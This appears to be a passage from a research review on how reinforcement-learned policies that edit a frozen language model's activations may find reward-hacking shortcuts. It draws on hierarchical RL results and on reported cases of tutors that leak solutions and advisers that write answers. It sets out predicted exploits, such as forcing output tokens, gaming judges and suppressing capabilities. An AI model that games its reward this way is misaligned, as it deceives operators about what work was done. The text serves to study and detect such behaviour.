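The cosine is 1 if the movement and the goal point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

The whole system is differentiable, so the obvious way to train it would be to send gradients from the worker's actions back through the worker into the manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that this would deprive the goals of "any semantic meaning" and turn them into ordinary internal variables. The gradient would change the goal g in whatever way makes rewarded actions more likely, even if g no longer corresponded to a movement of the state. For example, reversing the sign of every goal and of the worker's weights applied to it would leave the agent's behavior unchanged, but each goal would then point away from where the agent was going.

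They therefore blocked gradients from the worker to the manager and gave the manager its own update:

θ ← θ + η A ∇ cos(sₜ₊₁₀ − sₜ, gₜ)

Here θ is the manager's parameters, η is the step size, and A is the reward that followed minus the manager's estimate of it. Suppose the goal was (0, 1) and the agent moved by (1, 1), which gives a cosine of about 0.71. The update turns the goal towards (1, 1) if the reward was higher than the manager estimated, and away from it if the reward was lower. In both cases, the goal still refers to a direction of travel.

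Vezhnevets and colleagues also closed two loopholes. The update treats the states as fixed, because otherwise the manager could raise the cosine by changing its description of the environment instead of choosing better goals. The layer that passes goals to the worker has no constant term, so the worker cannot replace every goal with the same fixed vector and ignore the manager.

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, the system solved the first room in under 200 million steps, while a recurrent network without a hierarchy needed more than 300 million. Many of the system's learned goals pointed towards useful places such as the ladder and the key.

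In tests on several games, a version that let gradients flow from worker to manager and had no bonus did clearly worse. This supports training the two separately, but it is only indirect evidence that the goals had lost their meaning, because the test changed two things at once and measured scores. Under strict reward hiding, where the worker received only the bonus, it did better than the other altered versions but worse than a worker that also received the game's reward.

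### Goals the worker cannot reach

A goal can be clear but impossible to reach. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, ran into this problem with hierarchical actor-critic, in which each level (the manager) gives the level below (the worker) a state to reach within H attempts. The manager learns in hindsight, so if it sets state g as the subgoal and the worker ends up in s₁, training records the attempt as if the subgoal had been s₁. The manager can then learn which sequences of subgoals would lead to the final goal, even while the worker still often misses its subgoals.

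With H = 5, however, all of these records concern states that the worker reached in at most five steps. The manager also has a critic, a network that estimates the value of every possible subgoal, and no record corrects its estimates for distant ones. If an estimate happens to be too high, the manager starts to propose that subgoal. When Levy and colleagues trained the system this way, the managers always learned to exploit these errors by setting unrealistic subgoals that the critic valued highly.

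The remedy was to test 30% of the subgoals. During a test, the worker follows its current policy without its usual exploration noise. If it misses the subgoal, the manager receives a reward of −H, compared with −1 for an ordinary subgoal that has not yet led to the final goal. An impossible subgoal produces only penalties, so with H = 5 its estimated value falls towards −5. A subgoal that a better worker could reach keeps most of its value. For example, nine hindsight records at −2 and one failed test at −5 give an average of −2.3.

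Penalising every miss, including those caused by the worker's random exploration, also did significantly worse. Levy and colleagues think the managers learned to choose subgoals that were too close, because these are the easiest to reach despite the random exploration. A penalty for missed subgoals can therefore shift managers from setting subgoals that are too hard to setting ones that are too easy.

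### A worker that changes during training

When both levels learn at the same time, the manager's experience goes out of date. A command that once made a robot fall over may later make it walk. According to Murphy, this makes it hard for the manager to separate the effects of its own choices from those of changes in the worker.

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a method called HIRO. The manager sets a goal for how the position and posture of a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", should change over the next few steps. The worker's reward is the negative of its distance from that goal. Before the manager learns from an old record, HIRO replaces the recorded goal with one that would make the current worker likely to repeat the recorded actions. If an unskilled worker once responded to "move five units" by moving two,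 the recorded goal might become "move two units". HIRO tries ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random goals near that change.

Training without this correction often worked quite well, but the correction clearly helped on two harder tasks. In one, the ant had to push a block out of its way, and HIRO succeeded in 92% of attempts. In the other, the ant had to push a block into a chasm and cross on it, and HIRO succeeded in 66%. Nachum and colleagues also adapted the design of FeUdal Networks to these tasks, and it failed almost completely. Replacing HIRO's physical goals with learned ones was enough to cause most of this drop in success. However, the team had to reconstruct FeUdal Networks themselves, and the original's results in Atari games show that learned goals can work elsewhere.

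They also tried freezing the worker after two million steps of practice and then training only the manager. This did better than HIRO on a simple task in which the ant gathers apples and avoids bombs. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks, because different stages required different movements and the worker could no longer learn them. Freezing the worker keeps the manager's experience valid but limits the manager to what the worker can already do.

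Researchers disagree about how best to correct old records. Levy and colleagues argue that a HIRO manager may have to wait until its worker is competent, and their own method beat HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) objects that Levy and colleagues' hindsight goals suit the worker as it was when it acted, and so make the instability worse.

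### Internal reinforcement learning

The closest evidence for activation editing comes from *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that acts on a frozen network's residual stream. The paper calls the method "internal RL" and its upper level the metacontroller.

The tasks require an agent to visit coloured locations in a given order while avoiding walls and ignoring other colours. In one version the agent moves on a grid, and in the other it controls the individual joints of a simulated ant. Kobayashi and colleagues first trained a base model from scratch to predict the actions of expert agents, using a transformer for the grid and a different kind of sequence model for the ant. The training data contained no rewards or subgoal labels, but a linear classifier could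 still identify the current subgoal from the grid model's activations.

They then checked whether edits could control the behaviour. For each subgoal they trained a matrix U that changes the activation h halfway through the network:

h ← h + Uh

Activating these matrices in the right order made the frozen model complete longer sequences of subgoals, in combinations that did not occur in training. Edits near the middle of the network worked best.

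The metacontroller has to discover such edits without labels. At each step, an encoder proposes a code z̃ₜ, and a switching gate βₜ between 0 and 1 decides how much of it to use:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

A decoder turns zₜ into the matrix U. A gate value of 0 keeps the previous edit, and a value of 1 replaces it with a new one, so the gate does the same job as an option's termination rule.

The metacontroller learns from recordings before any reinforcement learning, and at this stage its encoder receives the whole recording, including future steps. Training minimises the error in predicting the expert's actions plus α times the KL divergence between the distribution of the proposed code and a standard normal distribution. When the gate is closed, the proposal has no effect, so the encoder can leave it at the standard distribution, where the KL term is zero. Sending a new, informative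 code increases that term. The KL term therefore works somewhat like a deliberation cost, although it penalises information instead of the switch itself.

With the base model frozen, the gate learned to be nearly always either open or shut, and it opened when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. In the ant task, the openings matched the subgoal changes almost perfectly, even though the ant moves continuously. This happened over a wide range of α values.

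When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the base model and the metacontroller together, most values of α produced a single switch at the start, so one code governed the entire sequence, as in the collapse to one option. A plausible explanation is that the encoder, which has access to future steps, puts the whole route into the first code, and a trainable base model learns to decode it. A frozen model cannot adapt to such a code. Joint training still minimised the training objective despite the collapse.

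In the reinforcement learning stage, a new policy that sees only the past replaces the encoder and learns to choose the codes, while everything else stays fixed. The agent earns a single reward only if it completes the whole sequence, and the sequences are longer than those in the recordings. Kobayashi and colleagues ran each method 30 times for up to a million episodes.

| Method | Switching | Result of reinforcement learning |
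|---|---|---|
| Internal RL with a frozen, pretrained base model | At changes of subgoal | High success rate |
| Metacontroller trained jointly with the base model | Mostly one switch at the start | Success stays near zero |
| Metacontroller forced to switch at every step | Every step | Promising start, then no real learning |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the base model's actions | None | Fails |

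The ordinary method failed because randomly varying single actions completed a task only about once in a million attempts. CompILE, an older hierarchical method that also learns from unlabelled recordings, failed too.

Forced switching failed for a different reason. Its success rate was relatively high at the start, though still so low that it is visible only on a logarithmic scale, so the edits could occasionally produce the right behaviour. But with a new choice at every step, a single reward at the end gives little indication of which choices mattered. Longer edits make this easier to work out because there are fewer choices.

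This is good evidence that a frozen base model can prevent the collapse to a single switch. It is less clear how much of the later success was due to freezing, because the jointly trained system in the reinforcement learning test had also skipped the separate pretraining of the base model. The tasks were also built from clear subgoals, and Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because of this controlled setting. Nobody has yet shown that the same switching pattern would appear in a large language model writing ordinary text, where subgoals lack clear boundaries.

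### Lazy agents

Teams of language models can also lose their division of labour. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, in which two agents take turns on a maths problem. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and sets intermediate goals, and a "reasoning" agent is supposed to do the calculations. Both use the same trainable model with different instructions. The only reward depends on the final answer, and training credits every turn equally.

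After training, the reasoning agent often copied or summarised what the planner had written, or returned a blank, and the planner did almost all the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues measured each turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to its text and calculating the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the next turn with and without the block. A small divergence means the turn had little influence. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent had much less than the planner.

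Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after it. Instructing the trained system not to give trivial responses raised its accuracy to 75.6% and narrowed but did not close the gap in influence. These accuracy differences are only three and six problems, too small to show much about whether laziness reduces accuracy, so the change in influence is the stronger finding.

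Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns. Suppose two conversations begin the same way and both end in a correct answer, one after two turns and the other after four. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the shorter conversation and 1/4 in the longer one. Training therefore reinforces the shorter conversation more strongly, unless the longer one's gradient at a given turn is at least twice as large before the division. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so the formula favoured them.

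They also claim that when both answers are wrong, the formula favours short conversations by penalising them less. Their inequality implies the opposite, because with a negative reward signal, the weight of 1/2 penalises the short conversation more than the weight of 1/4 penalises the long one. The bias they describe therefore applies to successful conversations, and its overall strength depends on how often the agents succeed.

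Removing the division by T reduced laziness but did not eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a reward for turns that influence what follows, and another for restarting at the right moment after earlier mistakes. With these changes, accuracy rose to 78.4%, which was 17 more correct answers than before training.

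## What these findings predict for activation editing

A hierarchy trained on one score tends to lose its division of labour unless something else maintains it, such as a switching cost, a separate reward for the worker, or a lower level that training cannot change. Most intervention policies have only the frozen lower level. The argument that they will find shortcuts has four premises:

1. The policy earns reward only for the final score.
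2. Nothing in that reward depends on using the base model's own competence.
3. The score does not register everything that an edit can damage.
4. Search finds simple, high-yield edits first.

If all four hold, training should tend to produce simple edits that raise the score by means nobody intended.

### Reward for the final score alone

In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) built an intervention policy that closely fits this premise. At each token, a small network reads the residual stream at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, and picks one of about 16,000 SAE features to add. The reward depends only on the finished output. For multiple-choice and maths questions, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

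Designers can reward other things. The drone controller's reward included penalties for crashes, and a KL penalty can keep the output close to that of the unedited model. The premise therefore describes a common design choice, not a necessary one. But any added term becomes part of the score, and the argument then applies to whatever the larger score omits. Designers also have little guidance on which terms to add. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that nobody has thoroughly examined how a hierarchy should combine its rewards.

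### No reward for the base model's competence

Write J(π) for the average score under intervention policy π:

J(π) = average of R(x, y), with y drawn from the edited base model

The reward R depends only on the prompt x and the output y. Two policies that produce the same outputs with the same probabilities therefore have the same J, even if one helps the base model reason and the other writes the answer into that model's activations. In tic-tac-toe, an edit that helped the model recognise a threat would receive the same reward as one that amplified "seven", if both led the model to play square 7.

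The reward also gives the policy no incentive to limit its edits. The policy can always choose not to edit, so allowing edits can never lower the best attainable score. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, options (actions that extend over several steps) tend to shrink to single steps for much the same reason.

A hierarchical agent can also score well without learning skills that last several steps. Option-critic agents improve as designers add options, but the improvement may not come from such skills. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, tested this in the four-room grid by forcing every option to stop after one step. Going from one option to eight still cut the expected path to the goal from 963 steps to 122, close to the 117 steps reached when the agent learned when to stop each option. The extra options helped because a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about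 60% of the states, but all eight were rarely wrong in the same state.

One objection is that using the base model's skills is usually the easiest way to get a high score, so the reward indirectly favours them. Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Jacobian Steer*, provide some support from robotics. They searched for new behaviours in a frozen controller for a simulated humanoid by sampling many candidate corrections, keeping the best and sampling again around those. One version of the method applied the corrections directly to the controller's computed joint targets. The other converted them into changes to the controller's input command, so the controller still produced every movement.

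One task was to lift a sliding shutter, get through the opening and stand up. Adjusting the controller's input succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. Correcting the joints directly never succeeded, because it also overrode the controller's balance. The best direct run crawled under the shutter on its torso and never stood up again.

An optimiser with access to both methods would have done better on this task by relying on the controller. But the direct search sacrificed the robot's balance for partial progress, even though it could have kept its corrections small enough to preserve balance. On another task, crossing a hurdle, both methods succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. The analogy to activation editing is only a loose one, because this was a search without reinforcement learning on a robot that can fall over. It suggests that a policy will rely on the base model's competence if the task is too hard without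 that competence and the available edits make it easy to use.

### What the score leaves out

Cho and colleagues also tested their policies on tasks the policies had not been trained on. The policy trained on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 10.3 points, while the policy trained on GSM8K left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. The MMLU reward scored only single-letter answers, so it could not reflect the damage to GSM8K.

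Cho and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to partly shared computation in the base model. They argue that a shortcut specific to one dataset would have caused damage in both directions, but such shortcuts could also cause damage in only one. For example, an edit that pushes the model towards a single answer letter could ruin a long calculation, while an edit that helps with calculations might have little effect on the choice of a letter.

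A better objection is that operators can avoid losses on other tasks by switching the policy on only for its own task. This is an advantage over fine-tuning, but it does not prevent losses within the task, such as the extra collisions in the drone experiments. It also does not help a general assistant, whose next task nobody knows in advance.

This premise is weak because it holds for nearly every score. Like the fact that a proxy can be hacked, it does not show that training will find a harmful change.

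### Simple edits first

Training reinforces an edit according to how much it raises the average score. Suppose a constant edit raises the chance of a correct answer by 2 percentage points on every prompt, while a specialised edit turns a wrong answer into a correct one on 1% of prompts. The constant edit adds 0.02 to the average score and the specialised one only 0.01. The policy also gets feedback on the constant edit from every prompt and does not have to learn when to use it.

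Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found an edit of this kind in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They used reinforcement learning to train a single vector at the last layer of the math language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a reward for correct answers. The vector closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. No later layer processes the vector, so it can only change how likely each token is, and its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first token of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the unedited model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

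Nobody designed the vector to do this, but it isn't reward hacking, because the model actually solved more problems. A simple edit becomes a hack only when the score omits something that matters. The finding was weaker in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the last-layer vector mainly promoted "Step" and closed only a modest part of the gap.

Training can also lock a policy into the first behavior that works. With option-critic's original settings, the update multiplies every advantage by 250 before it reaches the logits. If four actions are equally likely at first, a single sample with an advantage of 0.008 raises the sampled action's probability from 0.25 to about 0.71. The agent then rarely tries the others and may never correct an early mistake. Liu and Jing call this "policy necrosis". When they made 10% of a single option's actions random during the second half of training, its expected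 path fell from 307 steps to 55, even with the randomness switched off for the test.

Cho and colleagues guarded against a similar collapse by letting their policy choose only from a small starting set of features and those that have already been active in the current text. Without this restriction, the gain on ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 5.7 points to 2.4.

On HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, the learned policy gained 7.7 points, compared with 6.6 for always amplifying the most active feature and 3.9 for amplifying random features. The unedited scores varied so much between runs that these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that most of the gain did not require a learned policy. On BBQ, however, neither of the simpler methods beat the unedited model, so the policy's learned choices mattered.

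More complex edits can also score higher. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a vector at the second-to-last layer did better than one at the last layer, and vectors at all layers did better still. The premise is therefore a more reliable guide to what training finds early than to what it finds eventually. A stronger optimiser may move past the simple edits and, as Krakovna and colleagues expect, find more intricate loopholes.

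### A frozen base model as protection

Some hierarchies fail because the worker changes while the manager is learning. Freezing the base model removes this problem, which is the strongest reason to doubt the conclusion. Klissarov and colleagues describe a straightforward remedy, which is to train the parts separately and then freeze them. In internal RL, freezing the base model produced edits that matched real subgoals, whereas joint training mostly collapsed to a single switch.

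In *ASE*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022) found another benefit in animated characters. They trained a low-level policy to imitate clips of human motion, froze it, and trained an upper level to direct it by sending it vectors. The upper level's reward came partly from a discriminator, a network that judges whether a movement looks like the clips. They report that earlier work found that training against a fixed discriminator often produces unnatural movements that exploit its quirks. Such movements largely disappeared in their system because the low-level policy limited what the character could do.

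However, both systems had other safeguards besides frozen weights. In internal RL, the metacontroller learned its edits by imitation before it received any reward. Kobayashi and colleagues describe learning edits to the residual stream from scratch, without gradients through the base model, as "an exceedingly difficult setting" for reinforcement learning. Their reward was also hard to game, because a single wrong location ended the episode.

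In ASE, the upper level could send only unit-length vectors, like those the low-level policy had trained on. Peng and colleagues set this limit because the upper level might otherwise pick vectors far from those used in training and cause unnatural motion. Abrupt changes from one vector to the next could still make the character jitter, so they added the discriminator to the reward.

An intervention policy that can write any vector into the residual stream has neither safeguard. Freezing the base model can even make reward hacking easier, because a weakness in a frozen model stays in place while the policy learns to exploit it. Protection should therefore come mainly from restricting the policy to edits that the base model handles well, as it did in the drone experiments.

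### Can a small policy store the answers?

Another objection is that an intervention policy is too small to hold the answers to a benchmark, so any gain must come from the base model. This is convincing for constant vectors, because the same vector used at every token of every problem cannot contain a separate solution to each one. Sinii and colleagues interpret their earlier results with such vectors as evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills the model already has.

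Other policies have much more room to memorise answers. Cho and colleagues' policy adds 3.3–3.8% to the parameters of a two-billion-parameter model, or more than 60 million parameters. The answer to a four-choice question takes two bits, so 10,000 answers would fit in 1,250 parameters of 16 bits each. Retrieving the right answer for each question would be harder, and the policy might never learn to do it. Memorised answers would not help with new questions, so an ordinary held-out test would reveal the memorisation.

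Many shortcuts do not need stored answers. A policy can learn one answer format, one style that a judge prefers or one way of refusing, and apply it everywhere. The objection is stronger against takeover, because a policy that replaces the base model still needs the answer. A small network can learn tic-tac-toe but probably not competition mathematics, unless the base model has already computed the answer and the policy can just read it from the activations.

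### Where the analogy breaks

Unlike the worker in a feudal hierarchy, the base model earns no reward, receives no goal and does not learn to reach one.

Because the base model receives no reward, it has no incentive to take over the task or to leave the work to the policy, as the lazy agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiments did. It can still contribute little, but only if the policy's edits override it.

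The base model also receives no explicit subgoal. An edit changes a computation without specifying a target result, so nobody can test whether the base model reached one. The unreachable subgoals in Levy and colleagues' experiments therefore have no exact counterpart in activation editing. The closest is an activation that the base model never produces by itself. Such an activation may still lead to a high score, whereas an unreachable subgoal only looked valuable because the manager's estimates were wrong.

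The base model also does not adapt, so it cannot develop a private code with the policy, but it cannot learn to resist or compensate for a harmful edit either.

Activation editing also bypasses both of Dayan and Hinton's hiding rules. The base model gets no reward of its own for obeying, and the intervention policy reads the activations the base model uses to compute its next token. The policy can also change that computation at every token, which is the kind of control that information hiding is meant to prevent.

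### Six strategies to expect

The table rates how strongly the hierarchical findings support each prediction. A strategy with a low rating may still be likely, since there may be other reasons to expect it.

| Predicted strategy | Hierarchical finding | Sign that would reveal it | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant edit for all inputs | One option takes over the task, or several become nearly identical | Replacing every edit with the average edit barely changes the score | Moderate for the form of the edit, weak for any harm |
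| Takeover | The upper level chooses every step; lazy agents leave the work to the planner | The edits alone predict the answer, even when the base model cannot see the question | Moderate for tasks with few possible answers, weak for others |
| Format exploits | None | The gain disappears once the unedited model also has to answer in the right format | None from hierarchies |
| Pleasing a judge | None in favour; ASE's fixed lower level reduced it | The gain shrinks under a judge that played no part in training | None from hierarchies |
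| Capability suppression | None | Harmless tasks that need the same ability get worse | None from hierarchies |
| Abnormal internal states | Managers set unreachable subgoals; an upper level may send unfamiliar vectors | Edited activations fall outside the range seen in unedited runs | Moderate if edits are unlimited, weak if they are small |

The predictions about formats, judges and capability suppression come from general reward-hacking theory. They would also apply to fine-tuning or prompt search, because they depend on gaps in what the score measures, not on one model editing another.

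The prediction that a policy will settle on a constant edit is based on how options degenerate. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) lists options becoming very similar as a form of degeneration, alongside the two better-known collapses. It argues that the usual termination rule suppresses a weaker option before the agent has explored it properly. An intervention policy could likewise choose among thousands of features and still make nearly the same change every time. This would be harmless if the change were as useful as the "To" vector.

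The same policy is unlikely to show both a constant edit and a takeover on one task, because a takeover requires edits that differ from prompt to prompt. A constant edit carries no information about the prompt, so the base model still has to work out the answer. The Steerer's tic-tac-toe moves are the obvious place to look for a takeover (see "Producing the answer in the base model's place").

Format exploits require the least from the policy, since one small edit can correct the same mistake on every question (see "Exploiting the format and answer patterns of a benchmark"). The policy may also exploit the judge wherever a model supplies the reward. In Cho and colleagues' HarmBench experiment, the same classifier provided both the reward and the final score, which they acknowledge accounts for part of the gain (see "Exploiting a judge's taste for style").

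Whether the policy drives the base model into abnormal states depends largely on how far the policy can move an activation, as the limit in ASE suggests (see "Driving the base model into states it never enters by itself").

Capability suppression is closely related to deliberate unlearning, in which engineers try to make a network lose something it has learned. *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (2026) used only reward to train agents to change a network's weights, with unlearning among the intended uses. The agents met their editing objectives without making the network less useful overall. Reward can therefore teach an agent to make targeted changes without wider damage, at least when the designers check for that damage. Suppression becomes a hack when disabling a whole ability raises the score and nobody measures what else depended on it (see "Suppressing a whole capability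 to raise a score").

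## Producing the answer in the base model's place

When the Steerer amplified "seven" in tic-tac-toe, the language model may have already rated square 7 highly and needed only a small push, or the Steerer may have selected the move itself. The second case would be takeover, in which the intervention policy determines the answer and the base model only outputs it. In legitimate guidance, the policy changes how the base model works on a question, but the base model's own skill still produces the answer.

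### A test for takeover

Guidance and takeover can lead to the same output and the same reward. The difference is whether the same edits would still produce the right answer if the base model lacked the skill. For example, if the question is 17 × 24, an edit that makes the model write out its working leads to 408 only if the model can multiply, but edits that make "4", "0" and "8" the most likely tokens in turn produce 408 even if it can't.

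Nobody can cleanly remove one skill from a network, but an experimenter can approximate this by recording the policy's edits on the real question, then replaying them while the base model reads a blank prompt or an unrelated question. Only the edits carry information about the real question during the replay, so if the answers are still right, the edits contain them.

However, the policy may have copied the answer from the base model. If the early layers have already computed 408, the policy can read it from the activations and amplify it, and the replay succeeds even though the base model did the multiplication. The experimenter can check for this by training a simple classifier to read the answer from the activations that the policy receives. The Steerer is easier to judge in this respect because it read the board directly.

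Takeover can also be partial. For example, an edit can supply the right formula and leave the arithmetic to the base model. The share of the accuracy that remains in the replay is a rough measure of how much the edits contributed.

### When an edit can force a token

The mathematics is simplest for an edit just before the output matrix W, which is where the method in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* adds a separate vector at each position. Let wᵢ be the row of W for token i, and bᵢ a constant for that token. After an edit αu, the logit of token i exceeds that of token j by

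(wᵢ − wⱼ) · h + (bᵢ − bⱼ) + α (wᵢ − wⱼ) · u

The first two terms do not depend on the edit. The third grows without limit as α increases, provided that wᵢ · u is greater than wⱼ · u. The policy can therefore force token i, whatever the activation h, if there is a direction u for which

wᵢ · u > wⱼ · u for every other token j

In an example with a vocabulary of three tokens and no constants, adding the edit u = (0, 5) to the activation h = (2, 0) gives the edited activation (2, 5).

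| Token | Row of W | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 86.7% | 2 | 4.7% |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 11.7% | 5 | 95.3% |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −2 | 1.6% | −7 | below 0.001% |

Doubling the edit to (0, 10) raises the probability of token 2 to 99.97%, leaving the base model's preference for token 1 with almost no influence.

Some tokens can be impossible to force. Suppose a fourth token has the row (0, 0), so its logit is always 0. The other three logits average 0 for any activation, so at least one of them is always 0 or higher, and no edit can make the fourth token the single most likely one. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) concluded in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* that real language models seldom have such tokens. A policy with unlimited edits at this point can therefore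 make the base model write almost any text, one token at a time.

### Size, depth and capacity

Limiting the size of the edits changes this. In the example, token 1 leads token 2 by 2, and the shortest edit that closes the gap is (−1, 1), with a length of about 1.41. A policy limited to edits of length at most 1 therefore cannot make token 2 win, though it could if the lead were below 1.41. In general, small edits can change which token wins only when the lead is small.

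Moving the edit to an earlier layer offers limited protection. The later layers process the edited vector, which makes it harder to find an edit with a precise effect. But in most current transformers, each layer reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so the amount it can add is bounded, while the edit travels along the stream unchanged. A large enough edit at any layer will therefore dominate the stream at the output. A final rescaling step limits the probability of the token the edit promotes, but it doesn't change which token is most likely.

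A single fixed vector cannot supply the answers to a task whose answers vary. In the replay test, the base model reads the same blank question and receives the same edit every time, so its output probabilities never change. If there are four equally common answers, the model can be right at most 25% of the time. This limit holds at any layer and for a vector of any size.

An input-dependent policy can make a different edit for each question. Even a policy that controls only the strength of one direction just before the output matrix can force either of up to two tokens, one with a large positive strength and the other with a large negative strength, which is enough to answer yes-or-no questions. The policy that Cho and colleagues trained picks one of about 16,000 features per token. That choice can convey nearly 14 bits, and a four-choice answer needs only two. For short answers, the main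 limit on takeover is therefore the policy's ability to work out the answer.

### Tutors that hand over the solution

Reinforcement learning has produced something very like takeover in systems where the controller uses words. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a language model with seven billion parameters to tutor another language model in maths. The student's weights were frozen, like those of a base model. After a conversation of up to 16 turns, the student tried the problem several times with the conversation still in view, and the reward was

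share of correct attempts − λ, if any judge rejected the tutoring

The judges were language models that checked whether the tutor was helpful and avoided giving away the solution. If they approved, the tutor received no penalty. With λ = 0, only the student's success counted.

| Tutor | Gain in the student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
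| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the rate at which the tutor gave away solutions, despite instructions not to. Tutors with little or no penalty also used subtler shortcuts, such as reducing the problem to a question like "2+3=?". With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, the tutor kept about 85% of the gain while giving away fewer solutions than before training. The tutor could therefore earn most of the reward without doing the student's work, but training on the student's success alone still encouraged it to do so.

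A follow-up paper, *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), tried to remove the incentive by changing the exam. The student had to solve a variant of the problem and could see its own notes but not the tutor's words. The score was the student's improvement divided by the largest improvement possible, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.55 counted as 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. The full method also gave a fixed penalty to any conversation in which the tutor made a false statement or handed over the solution.

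Under this exam, handing over the solution no longer brought a higher score. A tutor trained without the penalty had a gain of 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the full method, but it handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31%. Macina and colleagues conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". They trained each version only once, on a four-billion-parameter model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

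The percentages also depend heavily on the measurement method. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave away the solution in 29.3% of conversations in the earlier paper and 93% in the later one. The later paper used a different judge and also counted conversations in which the model left only trivial work, so comparisons within each paper are more reliable than comparisons between them.

The persistence of handovers under the new exam is probably weak evidence about activation editing, because a tutor starts as a language model that has learned to answer questions and can keep doing so. An intervention policy usually starts with no such habit and would have to discover takeover through the reward. The jump from 29.3% to 89.5% is more relevant, because there the reward itself encouraged the behaviour. But that tutor could already solve many of the problems, which few intervention policies can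 do.

### Advisers that write the answer

A controller does not have to be stronger than the model it controls. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write advice for larger ones available only through a paid service. The reward depended on the larger model's final output. The adviser was meant to contribute knowledge of the task while the larger model did the reasoning.

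In maths and tax calculations, the adviser often wrote out a full solution, even though it only had to comment on the larger model's own first attempt. The larger model then repeated the adviser's solution or lightly changed it. In translating Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, the adviser offered several complete translations for the larger model to choose from. Asawa and colleagues call both behaviours "over-advising". The Kalamang translations improved from 28.1 to 43.7 on chrF, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while accuracy in maths rose only from 62% to 65%.

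Their examples from a simpler task show how the length of the answer matters. The adviser had to learn how long a review each reader wanted, and its instructions limited its advice to three or four sentences. For a reader who liked ten-word reviews, the trained adviser included a finished eleven-word review as an example. For a reader who liked 1,000-word reviews, it gave the length and some topics to cover, since a full review would not have fitted.

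Asawa and colleagues argue that over-advising is not necessarily a problem, because the system performs better on the task and the larger model keeps its general abilities. This is reasonable if the operator only wants correct translations, but less reassuring if they chose the larger model for its reliability, since a less capable model is now producing the answers.

Advisers also worked with models they were not trained with. An adviser trained with GPT-4o mini raised the Kalamang score of Claude 4.5 Haiku from 40.2 to 45.1. This transfer does not show whether the adviser guided the model or wrote the translation itself, because a finished translation is as useful to another model as good advice.

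A narrower channel makes it harder to pass on a complete answer. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), the adviser can only fill in fixed fields with values from preset lists, so it cannot write out a database query unless that query is on a list. The restriction would do little on a multiple-choice test, where one field with four values can convey the answer.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

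Interpretability researchers faced a similar question about probes long before anyone trained intervention policies. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's activations. A probe's high accuracy might mean that the activations represent parts of speech, or that the probe has learned the task by itself.

To distinguish between these explanations, Hewitt and Liang (2019) invented a task that the language model could not have learned in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that every occurrence of "run" might count as an adjective. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

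| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was barely better than the linear one at the real task but much better at memorising random tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model. Reducing the nonlinear probe to ten hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and made memorising much harder.

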